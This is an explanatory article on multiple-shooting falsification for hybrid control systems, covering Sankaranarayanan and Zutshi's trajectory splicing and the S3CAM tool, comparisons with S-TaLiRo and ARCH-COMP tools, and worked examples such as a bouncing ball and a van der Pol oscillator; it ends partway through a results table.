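# Multiple-shooting falsification and the S3CAM tool: the work of Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Aditya Zutshi

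## Searching for safety violations in control systems

Multiple-shooting falsification is a method for finding safety violations in models of control systems, such as the software and machinery that keep an engine idling or a house warm. It simulates many short pieces of the system's behaviour and tries to join some of them into one unbroken run that ends in a forbidden state. Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Aditya Zutshi developed three versions of it between 2013 and 2016. The S3CAM tool grew out of the 2014 version.

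Sankaranarayanan was on the computer science faculty of the University of Colorado Boulder, where Zutshi was a doctoral student in electrical, computer and energy engineering. Their co-authors Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, James Kapinski and Xiaoqing Jin worked at the Toyota Technical Center. Zutshi finished the doctorate in 2016, according to the staff profile *Aditya Zutshi* from Galois, where Zutshi later worked.

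### Hybrid systems and safety

A hybrid system is a system whose state changes continuously under differential equations and also jumps between discrete modes. A house with a thermostat is about the simplest example. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe one with two modes, heater on and heater off. Warm air flows in while the heater is on, and the house only exchanges heat with the outside while it is off, so the room temperature follows a different set of differential equations in each mode. The heater turns off when the room is five degrees above the chosen temperature and turns on again when it is five degrees below. The state of a hybrid system at any moment consists of the current mode and the values of the continuous variables.

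A safety property requires that no run from the allowed starting states reaches a given unsafe set. For the house, suppose the room starts at 27 °C and must never fall to 10 °C or below. The outside temperature may take any course between −20 and 50 °C, as long as it changes by no more than 5 °C an hour. The weather is an input that the house cannot control, and whoever tests the design may choose the worst weather permitted.

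Engineers usually ask whether a system is safe over a limited time. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) define this time-bounded reachability problem. Given a set X₀ of initial states, a set X_f of unsafe states and a time limit T, the problem is to decide whether there is an initial state x₀ in X₀, an input signal u and a time t no later than T such that the run from x₀ under u is in X_f at time t. They assume a deterministic model, so x₀ and u together fix the whole run. A "yes" answer therefore comes with a concrete counterexample, a run that anyone with the simulator can replay.

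### Why look for a bug instead of a proof

The safety question is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every hybrid system. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote in *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems* (2013) that this holds "for all but the simplest of cases", and known results support them. In their survey, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan list an algorithm for systems whose continuous variables are all clocks running at the same rate, with jumps that only compare clocks with fixed numbers or reset them. Adding one clock that can pause in some modes makes the problem undecidable. For a point that moves at a constant velocity within each of several flat-sided regions, the problem is decidable with two variables but undecidable with three. A realistic engine model is far more complicated than any of these systems.

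A particular system can sometimes be proved safe even though the general problem is undecidable. Verification tools often do this by computing a set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If that set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the real system may still never reach any of them, and the engineer is left with an abstract counterexample, a path in a simplified model that may not match a real run.

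Falsification instead presumes that the system is faulty and makes a best-effort search for a run that shows it. If the search finds such a run, the system is unsafe, up to the numerical accuracy of the simulator, no matter how crude the search was. A failed search does not prove that the system is safe. Falsification can therefore be used on large nonlinear models, to which proof methods seldom scale.

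### Robustness-guided search

The simplest way to falsify a property is to simulate the system from random starting states with random inputs and check each run for a violation. Every safe run produces the same result, "no violation", which doesn't help in choosing what to simulate next. Robustness-guided search instead gives each run a number that measures how close it came to a violation.

The user first writes the property as a formula in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. Take the requirement that a car's speed v stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. At any one instant the margin is 120 − v. The property has to hold at every instant, so the smallest margin counts:

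robustness = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − v(t))

If the limit is 120, a run that peaks at 112 has robustness 8, and one that peaks at 119 has robustness 1, which means it is closer to a violation. A run that peaks at 123 has robustness −3, and the negative value means it violates the limit. The robustness of a longer formula is computed from the robustness of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" flips the sign, "always" takes the minimum over a time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed this kind of measure for one temporal logic, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler did so for another.

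Falsification has now become a minimization problem, and the search runs in a loop:

1. An input such as the throttle position is a function of time, with infinitely many possible shapes. The user cuts it down to a few numbers by choosing control points, moments at which the search sets the input's value. Interpolation fills in the rest.
2. The optimizer picks a starting state and a value for each control point.
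3. The simulator computes the complete run.
4. A monitor computes the run's robustness. If it is negative, the search stops and reports the run.
5. Otherwise the optimizer uses the scores so far to pick the next starting state and input. It favours low scores, but most optimizers also make some random moves, because the robustness surface is rarely a single smooth bowl.

Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues published this loop as a toolbox, S-TaLiRo, in 2011. It works on models in Simulink, a graphical modelling program standard in the car industry, and its first release offered two optimizers, Monte Carlo sampling and a method based on ant colonies. In their demonstration, ten rooms share four heaters, which gives 3,360 modes, and each room has its own minimum temperature. The search varied fourteen numbers, which were the ten starting temperatures, each between 17 and 18 degrees, and four control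 points for the one input signal. It found a run with robustness −0.429, meaning that the temperatures crossed their limits by a little under half a degree in the tool's measure of distance. When a search runs out of time without finding a violation, S-TaLiRo returns the least robust run it found, from which an engineer may still learn where the design is weakest.

Sankaranarayanan developed S-TaLiRo with three others and co-wrote the 2010 paper on which its Monte Carlo sampling is based. All three multiple-shooting papers use S-TaLiRo as their main comparison, so they compare the new methods partly with his earlier work. New methods often look good because the researchers proposing them set up the rival carelessly. His familiarity with S-TaLiRo makes that less of a worry here, but does not rule it out.

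### Where the number stops helping

Robustness can guide a search only if it changes when the input changes. In *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016) report that on industrial models it often does not. Suppose a controller changes an alarm flag from 0 to 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and the property is that the flag stays below 0.5. Every run without an alarm has robustness 0.5, whether two of the conditions held or none did, and every run with an alarm has −0.5. An optimizer therefore can't tell which runs came closer to triggering the alarm, and does no better than random sampling. Zutshi and colleagues report that this often happens when the controller code tests complicated Boolean conditions on the state or keeps variables that record its operating mode.

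They also point to the difficulty of defining distance between states in different modes. In the house example, suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C and it is unsafe for the room to be at 15 °C or below while the heater is off. In one run the room falls to 14.5 °C with the heater on, and in another it stays at 16 °C with the heater off. The second run is one degree from the unsafe set. The first is already cold enough to be unsafe, but only if the heater switches off at the wrong moment, and there is no way to express that condition in degrees without knowing how the switching works. It is therefore unclear which run came closer. Zutshi and colleagues similarly complained in 2014 that S-TaLiRo needs a hybrid distance to perform efficiently, and that building one takes detailed knowledge of the system.

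Deshmukh, Fainekos and colleagues (2015) described a further problem, "simulation-explosion", in *Beyond single shooting*, a one-page abstract for a conference talk. As the system grows, the search needs more simulations, and each one takes longer. They gave no figures, but Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan both helped build S-TaLiRo, so the criticism comes from people with good reason to want robustness-guided search to work. Their proposed remedies were to use fewer or shorter simulations, and to make a rare bug easier to hit by temporarily enlarging the initial set, the unsafe set and the switching conditions.

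### One long run or several short ones

S-TaLiRo and Breach, a similar tool by Donzé, both use single shooting. Each candidate is one starting state and one input signal, which the simulator follows from beginning to end. The name "single shooting" comes from numerical mathematics, where one way to find a trajectory that hits a target is to guess a start, shoot, measure the miss and correct the aim. On long runs, the correction becomes more sensitive to small errors. If the effect of a small change in the starting state doubles every second, it is four times as large after two seconds and about a million times as large after 20.

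Multiple shooting divides the time span into pieces and gives each piece its own starting state. The search adjusts all the starting states together until every piece ends where the next one begins. Hans Georg Bock and Karl-Josef Plitt described the method in 1984 for optimal control, the problem of choosing inputs that steer a system best by a chosen measure. Control engineers mostly apply it to systems without mode switches. Zutshi and Sankaranarayanan adapted it to hybrid systems, which switch between modes, and to falsification, where the first piece starts in an allowed initial state, the last one ends in the unsafe set, and the search adjusts the pieces to shrink the gaps between them.

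This change of approach helps with each of the problems above. Short pieces take little computation to simulate, and their end points shift less when the starting point changes. The search also no longer has to measure how far a safe run is from the unsafe set, since its chain of pieces already ends in that set. It only has to compare the end of one piece with the start of the next, and it can require both to be in the same mode, so nobody has to decide how many degrees a mode switch should count as.

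Multiple shooting has two drawbacks. A chain with gaps is not a run of the system, and the gaps may never close. The simulator must also be able to start from any state, including one in the middle of a run, so the model has to expose its full internal state. Zutshi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. A whole-run search needs only the initial state, the inputs and any outputs used in the property, which can be much easier to arrange for a large industrial model.

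### Robustness-guided tools in 2026

Whole-run search has kept developing since these papers appeared. Its main public test is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between tools that test or verify hybrid systems. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) compare eight tools. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and normally at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams run the experiments on their own machines, and the organizers recheck the reported violations where their validation software supports the model. Three of the tools descend from S-TaLiRo or use it. Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python version, ARIsTEO builds on it, and ATheNA calls it to compute robustness.

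One of the benchmark requirements is the speed limit from the example above, applied to a model of an automatic transmission with throttle and brake as inputs. With inputs that hold constant between fixed control points, the results were:

| Tool | How it chooses the next run | Trials with a violation, out of 10 | Mean simulations in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No guidance | 0 | – |
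| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximate model, then checks on the original | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | Mixes robustness with a hand-written score | 0 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimization | 5 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 30.7 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | Divides the search space into ever smaller regions | 10 | 30.5 |
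| GLLMPro | A large language model proposes inputs | 10 | 1 |

The ConBO-LS figure looks worse than it should because that optimizer had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the transmission model. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and found a violation with its first simulation in every trial. Its prompts kept the original signal names, so the language model could probably use common knowledge about cars, and full throttle with no brake is the obvious input to try. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on one requirement about the distances between five cars in a line, succeeding in seven of ten trials while random sampling succeeded in all ten.

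The speed limit is also an unusually hard case. Random sampling found violations of the other nine transmission requirements in every trial, so those requirements are of little use for measuring the value of guidance. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner and advise engineers to choose a tool based on their own needs.

S3CAM was not among the eight. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes six tools and *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) lists that year's participants, and neither group includes S3CAM. The category's reports go back to 2017, and none has Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan, Deshmukh, Kapinski or Jin as an author. Recent reports include all participants as authors, so S3CAM has almost certainly never taken part. The evidence on how multiple shooting compares with robustness-guided search comes from papers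 by S3CAM's developers, who ran their comparisons against the S-TaLiRo of a decade ago.

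## Trajectory splicing: closing the gaps along a known sequence of modes

Trajectory splicing starts from an abstract counterexample, a sequence of modes that leads to the unsafe set, and searches for an actual run that follows the same sequence. Zutshi and colleagues introduced the method in 2013 and illustrated it with a bouncing ball.

### The bouncing ball

The ball moves sideways at a constant speed and falls with a gravitational acceleration of 1. Each time it hits the ground, it rebounds with 0.75 of its vertical speed. Four initial values determine each run: the horizontal position x (−0.1 to 0.1), the height y (3 to 4), the horizontal speed vx (4 to 10) and the vertical speed vy (−5 to 5, with upward positive). The unsafe set is a box with x from 330 to 330.1 and y from 1 to 1.1, and the ball has 40 seconds to reach it.

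Flow*, a verification tool, could not prove the ball safe because its estimate of the reachable states overlapped the box. Zutshi and colleagues concluded from the estimate that any violation needs "exactly 5 bounces", meaning five flights with four impacts between them. Simple arithmetic confirms that only the fifth flight can pass through the box, since even the fastest ball ends its fourth flight near x = 307, and no ball rises above 0.93 after a fifth impact.

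Random testing found 3 violations in 100,000 runs, which took about 21 minutes on four processor cores. S-TaLiRo found none in an hour, and the lowest robustness it reached was small but positive. Splicing found a violation within 2 seconds. The published run, which is simple enough to check by hand, starts at x = −0.09996, y = 3.999, vx = 9.8672 and vy = 4.968.

The ball first lands with speed √(4.968² + 2 × 3.999) ≈ 5.717, after 4.968 + 5.717 ≈ 10.7 seconds. It rebounds at 0.75 × 5.717 ≈ 4.287. Under a gravity of 1, a flight from the ground lasts twice its launch speed, so the second flight takes about 8.6 seconds. The rest follow in the same way:

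| Flight | Upward speed at start | Ends at (s) | x at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.968 | 10.7 | 105.3 |
| 2 | 4.287 | 19.3 | 189.9 |
| 3 | 3.216 | 25.7 | 253.4 |
| 4 | 2.412 | 30.5 | 301.0 |
| 5 | 1.809 | reaches x = 330 at 33.45 | – |

The ball reaches x = 330 about 2.9404 seconds into the fifth flight, at a height of

1.8088 × 2.9404 − 2.9404² / 2 ≈ 0.996

The box starts at a height of 1, and the ball is already falling, so it misses by about 0.004. Most of the miss comes from rounding in the published numbers. The most favourable unrounded values give a height of 0.9994, and the remaining 0.0006 is within the error of 0.001 that Zutshi and colleagues accept. The run only just touches the corner of the box. It is also very sensitive to its starting values, since adding 0.001 to the first vertical speed raises the ball at x = 330 by about 0.006.

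### Segments, gaps and the optimization problem

Splicing gives each flight its own starting state. The general method takes a sequence of modes m₀, m₁, …, m_N with a known jump from each mode to the next. Segment i starts in mode mᵢ at a state sᵢ and runs for a dwell time τᵢ, and the simulator computes its end state eᵢ. A segmented trajectory is a sequence of these segments, where the end of one need not meet the start of the next.

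Some jumps change the state, as the bounce changes the ball's vertical speed. Let rᵢ be the rule for the jump out of mode mᵢ. The gap after segment i is then the distance d between rᵢ(eᵢ), where the jump would put the system, and sᵢ₊₁, where the next segment actually starts. The gap cost is the sum of these distances, and the search tries to bring it down to zero:

minimize d(r₀(e₀), s₁) + d(r₁(e₁), s₂) + … + d(r_{N−1}(e_{N−1}), s_N)

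The optimizer may change every starting state sᵢ and every dwell time τᵢ, subject to these constraints:

- s₀ lies in the initial set.
- e_N lies in the unsafe set.
- Every other eᵢ satisfies the guard of its jump, the condition under which the jump can happen. For the ball, the guard is that it is at ground level and moving down.
- Each segment stays within the invariant of its mode, the region where that mode applies. For the ball, this is y ≥ 0.
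- Each dwell time lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

The ball's trajectory has five segments, each with four state variables and a dwell time, so the optimizer adjusts 25 numbers. A whole-run search adjusts only the four starting values, but it has to find values that take the ball through all four impacts in a single run.

Impacts cause problems for optimizers that use gradients, the derivatives that indicate which small changes reduce the objective. At 10.7 seconds into a run, a ball that landed at 10.69 seconds is rising at about 4.3, while one that will land at 10.71 seconds is still falling at about 5.7. A tiny change at the start can therefore produce a large jump in the state. Within a single flight there is no such jump. After a time τ the height is y + vy·τ − τ²/2, so raising y by a small amount raises the final height by the same amount, and raising vy raises it by τ times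 as much. For equations with no exact solution, a standard technique, sensitivity analysis, computes these derivatives numerically alongside the simulation. Zutshi and colleagues passed them to fmincon, a general-purpose optimizer in MATLAB.

The invariant is the hardest constraint to handle, because it applies at every instant of a segment. Zutshi and colleagues suggest dropping it and restarting if the result is unacceptable, or enforcing it only at the ends of each segment. Splitting a segment into shorter ones makes the second option stricter. Checking the invariant during simulation is also possible, but can make the problem discontinuous and slow to solve.

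If the cost is zero, the segments join into a real run. In practice, Zutshi and colleagues stop at a cost of 0.001 and confirm the result by simulating from s₀ with the dwell times the optimizer found. A positive cost rules out a violation along that sequence only if it is the lowest cost possible. The problem is generally nonconvex, so the optimizer may have stopped at a local minimum.

### Adjusting one segment at a time

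The optimization problem grows with the length of the mode sequence, so Zutshi and colleagues also tried a decomposed version. It adjusts the starting state and dwell time of one segment while holding the others fixed, then moves to another segment, and repeats until nothing changes. For the ball, each subproblem has five variables regardless of the number of flights.

They proved that a segmented trajectory is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the full problem exactly when each of its segments is a KKT point of its own small problem. A KKT point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a local optimum under constraints. The decomposed version therefore stops at the same kind of point as the full one. The proof uses the fact that every constraint involves only one segment and that changing a segment affects only the gaps on either side of it, so the conditions for the full problem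 split into one group per segment.

This does not guarantee that the decomposed search converges, or that it finds a point with zero cost. The proof also requires a differentiable cost. Euclidean distance has a kink where a gap closes, and the search can get stuck there because moving either of two joined segments alone reopens the gap, even when moving both together would lower the total cost. Squaring the distances removes the kink.

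### Results on a grid of 625 modes

The main test was NAV-30, a standard benchmark in which a particle moves across a 25-by-25 grid. Each of the 625 cells is a mode with its own linear differential equations, and the particle can make about 2,500 possible jumps between neighbouring cells. Zutshi and colleagues changed the initial set to make the problem harder and chose four target cells, labelled P, Q, R and S.

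| Target | Hits in 100,000 random runs | S-TaLiRo (s) | Direct splicing (s) | Decomposed splicing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 482 | 0.3 | 290 |
| Q | 5 | 2,443 | 0.5 | 113 |
| R | 1 | 474 | 3 | 285 |
| S | 110 | 564 | 8 | 1,721 |

The paper's text gives slightly different counts of random hits, 2 for Q and 105 for S. The random runs took 200 minutes in total. The S-TaLiRo times are from the better of two attempts.

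Direct splicing was between 70 and about 4,900 times as fast as S-TaLiRo, but the comparison favors splicing because its times cover only the mode sequences that led to a violation. Zutshi and colleagues listed likely sequences up to a given length and ran the optimizer on each, but they do not report how many sequences failed or how long those took. They also had "some user guidance to narrow the search space" when listing the sequences, while S-TaLiRo was run without such guidance.

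This help could be very useful because, counting only shortest routes, the grid has 120 routes from the starting cell to P and more than 13 million to S, although the dynamics rule out most of them. On the other hand, Zutshi and colleagues report that unsuccessful sequences ended with objective values between 0.5 and 1, and that a few iterations were usually enough to recognize them. Abandoning these sequences early would save much of the time, but they did not measure how much.

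The decomposed version was much slower than the direct one on every target, and on S it was also slower than S-TaLiRo. It needed between 341 and 2,680 iterations. Zutshi and colleagues suggest that it may do better on longer sequences, which they had not tested.

### Insulin control

They also tested two models of an artificial pancreas, a controller that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. In the model with two modes, they looked for dangerous glucose levels in 18 simulated patients. They found high glucose, at or above 22 mmol/L, in five patients and low glucose in one. The optimizer took between 0.5 and 8 seconds per case. In three of these six cases, 10,000 random runs produced no violations, but in another they produced 293, so that case was not hard.

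The limit for low glucose was −0.9 mmol/L. An actual concentration can't be negative, so the model may measure glucose relative to a patient's normal level. Zutshi and colleagues do not explain the limit, but RWTH Aachen's *glycemic control*, which describes a model of the same type, lists the normal level as a separate constant.

In the second model, which has six modes, splicing found a high-glucose run in 2.7 seconds. Violations were common in this model, and random testing found 294 in 10,000 runs, but the 10,000 runs took 7,470 minutes. The study has no S-TaLiRo results and lists only the cases where splicing succeeded. It therefore shows that splicing can find rare violations in a realistic model, but it does not measure how often splicing misses them.

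### Finding the right sequence

Splicing depends on someone supplying a good sequence of modes. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and even with the right sequence, the optimizer can stop at a local minimum where the gaps stay open. Some whole-run methods also need a sequence of modes. In *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent*, Abbas and Fainekos (2011) fix one before looking for the least robust run that follows it.

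Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, addressed both problems by alternating between splicing and exploration. Their algorithm keeps a collection of states and records which ones a simulation has connected. A step from one state to another has length zero if a simulation connects them, and length equal to the distance between them if they are merely in the same mode. No other steps are allowed. A shortest-path algorithm finds the shortest chain from the initial set to the unsafe set, and a gradient-based optimizer tries to close its gaps. If that fails, the algorithm adds random states, simulates forwards and backwards from them, and tries again. A single segment may pass through several modes, so nobody has to choose the mode sequence in advance.

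Kuřátko and Ratschan proved that their algorithm finds a violation with probability 1 if one exists. The proof assumes, among other things, that simulation is exact and that there is a violating run around which the system behaves smoothly and the optimizer converges. It gives no bound on the search time. On a navigation benchmark with 16 modes, the algorithm succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. A simpler method, which optimizes from random whole runs of a fixed maximum length, succeeded in 85 or 89, depending on that length. They did not compare their algorithm with S-TaLiRo or the 2013 method.

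Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) instead automated the choice of sequence in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*. They object that users of the 2013 method usually pick the sequence by watching simulations, which may never show the violating behaviour. Their tool computes a region containing all reachable states and extracts every mode sequence that might lead to the unsafe set, shortest first. The same computation bounds where each segment can start and end and how long it can last, which narrows the optimizer's search. The tool then checks whether the resulting run respects the invariants. If it does not, the tool adds a penalty at the points of violation and reruns the optimizer.

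They tested the tool on 19 problems with and without these bounds. It solved all 19 with the bounds and 7 without them. Both versions took their sequences from the reachability analysis, so the difference comes from the bounds alone. Of the 7 problems both versions solved, 4 took longer with the bounds, including one that went from 8 seconds to 55. In the best case, the bounds cut the time from 1,788 seconds to 213.

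Their tool can also spend hours on sequences that fail. On one problem with 25 modes, it tried 231 sequences before one worked, which took more than ten hours. All 19 test problems have linear dynamics within each mode, so the results do not show whether the bounds would help on nonlinear systems, which the 2013 method can also handle. Bogomolov and colleagues chose not to compare their tool with S-TaLiRo because the result would mostly reflect the difference between MATLAB and C++ optimizers.

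Splicing is still in use for linear systems. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) describes SAT-Reach, a tool that uses a logic solver to list mode sequences, reachability analysis to examine each one, and splicing to find an unsafe run.

Whole-run search can now find similarly rare violations without a mode sequence. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a decision tree on simulated runs to predict which starting states come closest to a violation, and then simulated from those states. On a navigation problem where about 3 in 100,000 random runs were unsafe, their tool found a violation in all ten trials, taking 148 seconds on average. Splicing took 0.3 seconds on P, which was about as hard for random testing, but the 148 seconds cover the whole search,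 on a different problem and a faster computer.

Zutshi and colleagues themselves gave up the fixed mode sequence in 2014, when they moved to searching a grid of cells.

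## S3CAM: searching a grid of cells with short simulations

The 2014 method lays a grid over the state space, runs short simulations to find which cells lead to which, and looks for chains of cells from the initial set to the unsafe set. It then simulates complete runs from the start of the most promising chains. If none of these runs reaches the unsafe set, it searches again with smaller cells. The method needs neither a mode sequence nor the system's equations. Zutshi and colleagues published it without naming the tool, and first called it S3CAM in their 2016 paper. According to Galois, the work won a best paper award at EMSOFT 2014, a conference on embedded software.

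### A rare violation in an oscillator

Zutshi and colleagues explain the method on the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables and no mode switches:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −5(x₁² − 1)x₂ − x₁

The first term of the second equation speeds the motion up while x₁ is between −1 and 1 and slows it down outside that range. Runs that start near the centre therefore move outwards and settle into a repeating loop. Both variables start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the unsafe set is a box with x₁ from −1.2 to −0.8 and x₂ from −6.7 to −5.7. One of 1,000 random runs reached the box.

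### From states to cells

The tool finds the cell that contains a state by cutting off each coordinate after k decimals. With k = 1, the state (0.37, 0.24) belongs to the cell from 0.3 to 0.4 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.3 in x₂, which is labeled by its corner (0.3, 0.2). Cutting off decimals makes the cells around zero twice as wide as the others, because −0.04 and 0.04 both become 0. In 2016 Zutshi and colleagues rounded down instead, which makes all cells equally wide. In a hybrid system the label also includes the mode, so states in different modes never share a cell.

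The tool stores a cell only once a simulation has reached it, so it never builds the whole grid. If each of 14 variables ranges over 10 units, a full grid with k = 1 has 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸, cells. Users can choose a different cell size for each variable, since the variables of a real system may have very different ranges.

The cells form a graph, with an edge from cell C to cell D if some permitted input takes some state in C to a state in D after a fixed time step Δ. A path from an initial cell to an unsafe cell is an abstract counterexample. It also describes a segmented trajectory, in which each edge supplies one segment and each segment starts in the cell where the previous one ended, usually at a different point.

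### Scatter-and-simulate

Working out exactly which edges exist would require symbolic reasoning about the equations, which is often infeasible for nonlinear systems. The tool samples them instead:

1. Draw random states from the initial set and put their cells on a list.
2. Take a cell off the list and draw K random states inside it, each with a random input.
3. Simulate each of these states for Δ seconds.
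4. Find the cell where each simulation ends and record an edge to it. If the cell is new, add it to the list.
5. If a simulation reaches the unsafe set, mark the cell it started from as unsafe.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty or the graph has L cells.

The tool does not expand a cell that is more steps from the initial set than the time limit T allows. For the oscillator, Zutshi and colleagues drew 60 states per cell and stopped at 200 cells.

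The tool then looks for the path with the smallest gaps. For each pair of consecutive edges, it takes the smallest distance between the end of any segment recorded on the first edge and the start of any segment recorded on the next. A small modification of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, finds the path with the smallest sum of these distances. The sum can be lower than the total gap in any actual chain of segments, because the tool may use different segments of the same edge to measure the gaps before and after it. This matters little because the tool uses the sum only to rank paths. If no path exists, the tool samples again with larger values of K and L.

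### Checking and refining

To check the candidates, the tool draws random states from the initial cells of the lowest-weight paths and simulates complete runs from them. If a run is a violation, the tool reports its initial state, inputs and mode changes. Otherwise, the tool shrinks the cells and explores again, but only in the regions along the candidate paths.

This loop is a form of CEGAR, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which verification tools also use. The coarse model in those tools includes everything the real system can do, whereas the S3CAM graph contains only the edges that sampling found, so the absence of a path in the graph does not prove that the real system has none.

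Zutshi and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing the search. The tool can restart from the initial cells of the candidate paths, or it can keep every cell along those paths and ignore the rest of the grid. Both worked about equally well, and all the published results come from restarting at the initial cells, which was easier to program. In that version, the short simulations mainly identify promising starting regions, and an ordinary whole-run simulation finds the violation. For the oscillator, the tool found a path at each of three cell sizes, with ε equal to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and then a real violation. Here ε is the greatest distance between a cell's label and any state in the cell.

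### How small the gaps become

The end of one segment and the start of the next lie in the same cell. Each is within ε of the cell's label, so they are at most 2ε apart. A path that fits within the time limit has at most T/Δ segments, and it has one gap fewer than it has segments. Therefore:

gap cost ≤ 2ε × T/Δ = 2Tε/Δ

The gaps add up to at most 4 when T = 10, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and to at most 0.4 when ε = 0.01. On the decimal grid, the true limits are half as large, because the cells are only ε wide and Zutshi and colleagues measure distance by the coordinate that differs most.

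The bound does not indicate how close a real run comes to the unsafe set. A run from the same initial state follows the first segment, then continues from where that segment ended, and may move further from the rest of the chain with every step.

### How many samples each cell needs

Suppose a random sample from a cell follows a particular edge with probability p. The chance that K independent samples all miss the edge is (1 − p)^K. To find the edge with probability at least c, this chance must be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

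K ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.05 and c = 0.95, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 samples are enough, one fewer than the 60 used for the oscillator.

The guarantee applies to one edge at a time. If a violation requires ten edges in a row, each with probability 0.05, then 59 samples per cell find all ten only about 61% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes 103 samples per cell. Rarer edges need far more samples, with 2,995 for a single edge of probability 0.001. However, a system may have many paths to the unsafe set, and the search needs to find only one.

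### Choosing the time step

A longer time step means fewer gaps, but each simulation covers more mode switches and nonlinear motion, so its end point depends on its start in a more complicated way. When Δ equals the time limit T, each segment is a complete run and the method loses the benefit of multiple shooting.

With a very short step, the graph stops reflecting how the system moves. If a point moves right at speed 1 across cells of width 1, with Δ = 0.1, any state in the last tenth of a cell crosses into the next cell within one step, so the graph has an edge from every cell to its right-hand neighbour. A path of ten edges then crosses ten cells in one second, although the point actually moves only one cell width in that time. The high gap cost of such a path helps to rank it low, but the graph has many paths like it. Zutshi and colleagues show the oscillator's graph for steps of 0.25,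 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, but they give no rule for choosing Δ, which the user has to set.

### Where the guarantees stop

Zutshi and colleagues call an edge robust if a random sample has a positive probability of following it. They prove that the search reaches an unsafe cell with probability 1 as K and L grow without bound, provided that a path of robust edges leads to that cell within the time limit and the search eventually processes every cell on its list.

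Some edges are not robust. For example, if a point moves at speed 1 along a line and Δ = 1, the graph has an edge from the cell [0, 1] to the cell [2, 3] only because the point at exactly 1 moves to exactly 2. A uniform random sample from [0, 1] hits 1 with probability 0, so no number of samples will find this edge. Zutshi and colleagues argued in 2016 that such edges seldom exist in practice and that numerical errors would make them hard to simulate. A bigger practical concern is that a sample can be extremely unlikely to find even a robust edge. If that probability is one in a million, the search needs about three million samples per cell.

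Their other example shows that closing the gaps is not always enough. A system starts in a mode where x grows at rate 1 and y at rate 2. When x + y reaches 4, it switches to a mode in which nothing moves. Both variables start between 0 and 0.5, and the unsafe set is the box with x from 2 to 3 and y from 4 to 5, in the moving mode. No run can reach the box, because every run stops at x + y = 4 and x + y is at least 6 everywhere in the box.

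Now take two segments of one second each, for some small ε:

- From (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε) to (1.5 − ε, 2.5 − ε), which ends just before the switching line.
- From (1.5 + ε, 2.5 + ε) to (2.5 + ε, 4.5 + ε), which starts just past the line and ends in the unsafe box.

The gap between them is 2ε and shrinks to zero with ε. In the limit, the segments meet at (1.5, 2.5), on the line where the real system stops. The chain exists only because the search may start a segment beyond the line in the moving mode, a state no real run can reach. S3CAM would not report a false violation here, since it reports only runs that a complete simulation confirms, but it could waste time refining a path that no real run can follow.

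Zutshi and colleagues prove that the segmented trajectories do converge to a real violation under two conditions:

- Every cell on a later path lies inside a cell on an earlier path.
- After some number of refinements, the state at the end of a step depends continuously on the state at its start, for each fixed input, in every cell on the paths.

The switching system violates the continuity condition because a state on one side of the line stops while a state on the other side moves on. Systems without mode switches satisfy it as long as their equations are reasonably smooth. A bouncing ball satisfies it except when an impact happens exactly at the end of a step. The theorem also assumes that the search finds a path at every refinement, which a limited number of samples cannot guarantee.

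### Results on 21 properties

Zutshi and colleagues ran their tool and S-TaLiRo ten times on each of 21 properties, with a limit of one hour per run. Scatter-and-simulate found a violation in every run. S-TaLiRo found one in all ten runs for 13 of the properties, and in 29 of the 80 runs on the other eight.

The table lists seven of those eight, omitting one oscillator property, and adds two others on which both tools always succeeded. The idle speed controller has to keep an engine within 35 rpm of 800 rpm while loads such as the air conditioning vary. The quadcopter model has 14 state variables, and the search is for starting conditions that make it unstable. The random-testing column shows the total time for the random runs divided by the number of violations, a rough estimate of how long random testing takes to find one.

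| Property | Violations in 100,000 random runs | Random testing, minutes per violation | S-TaLiRo successes out of 10 | S-TaLiRo mean (min) | Scatter-and-simulate mean (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 36 | 3.7 | 3 | 20.6 | 3.1 |
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 6.7 | 1 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
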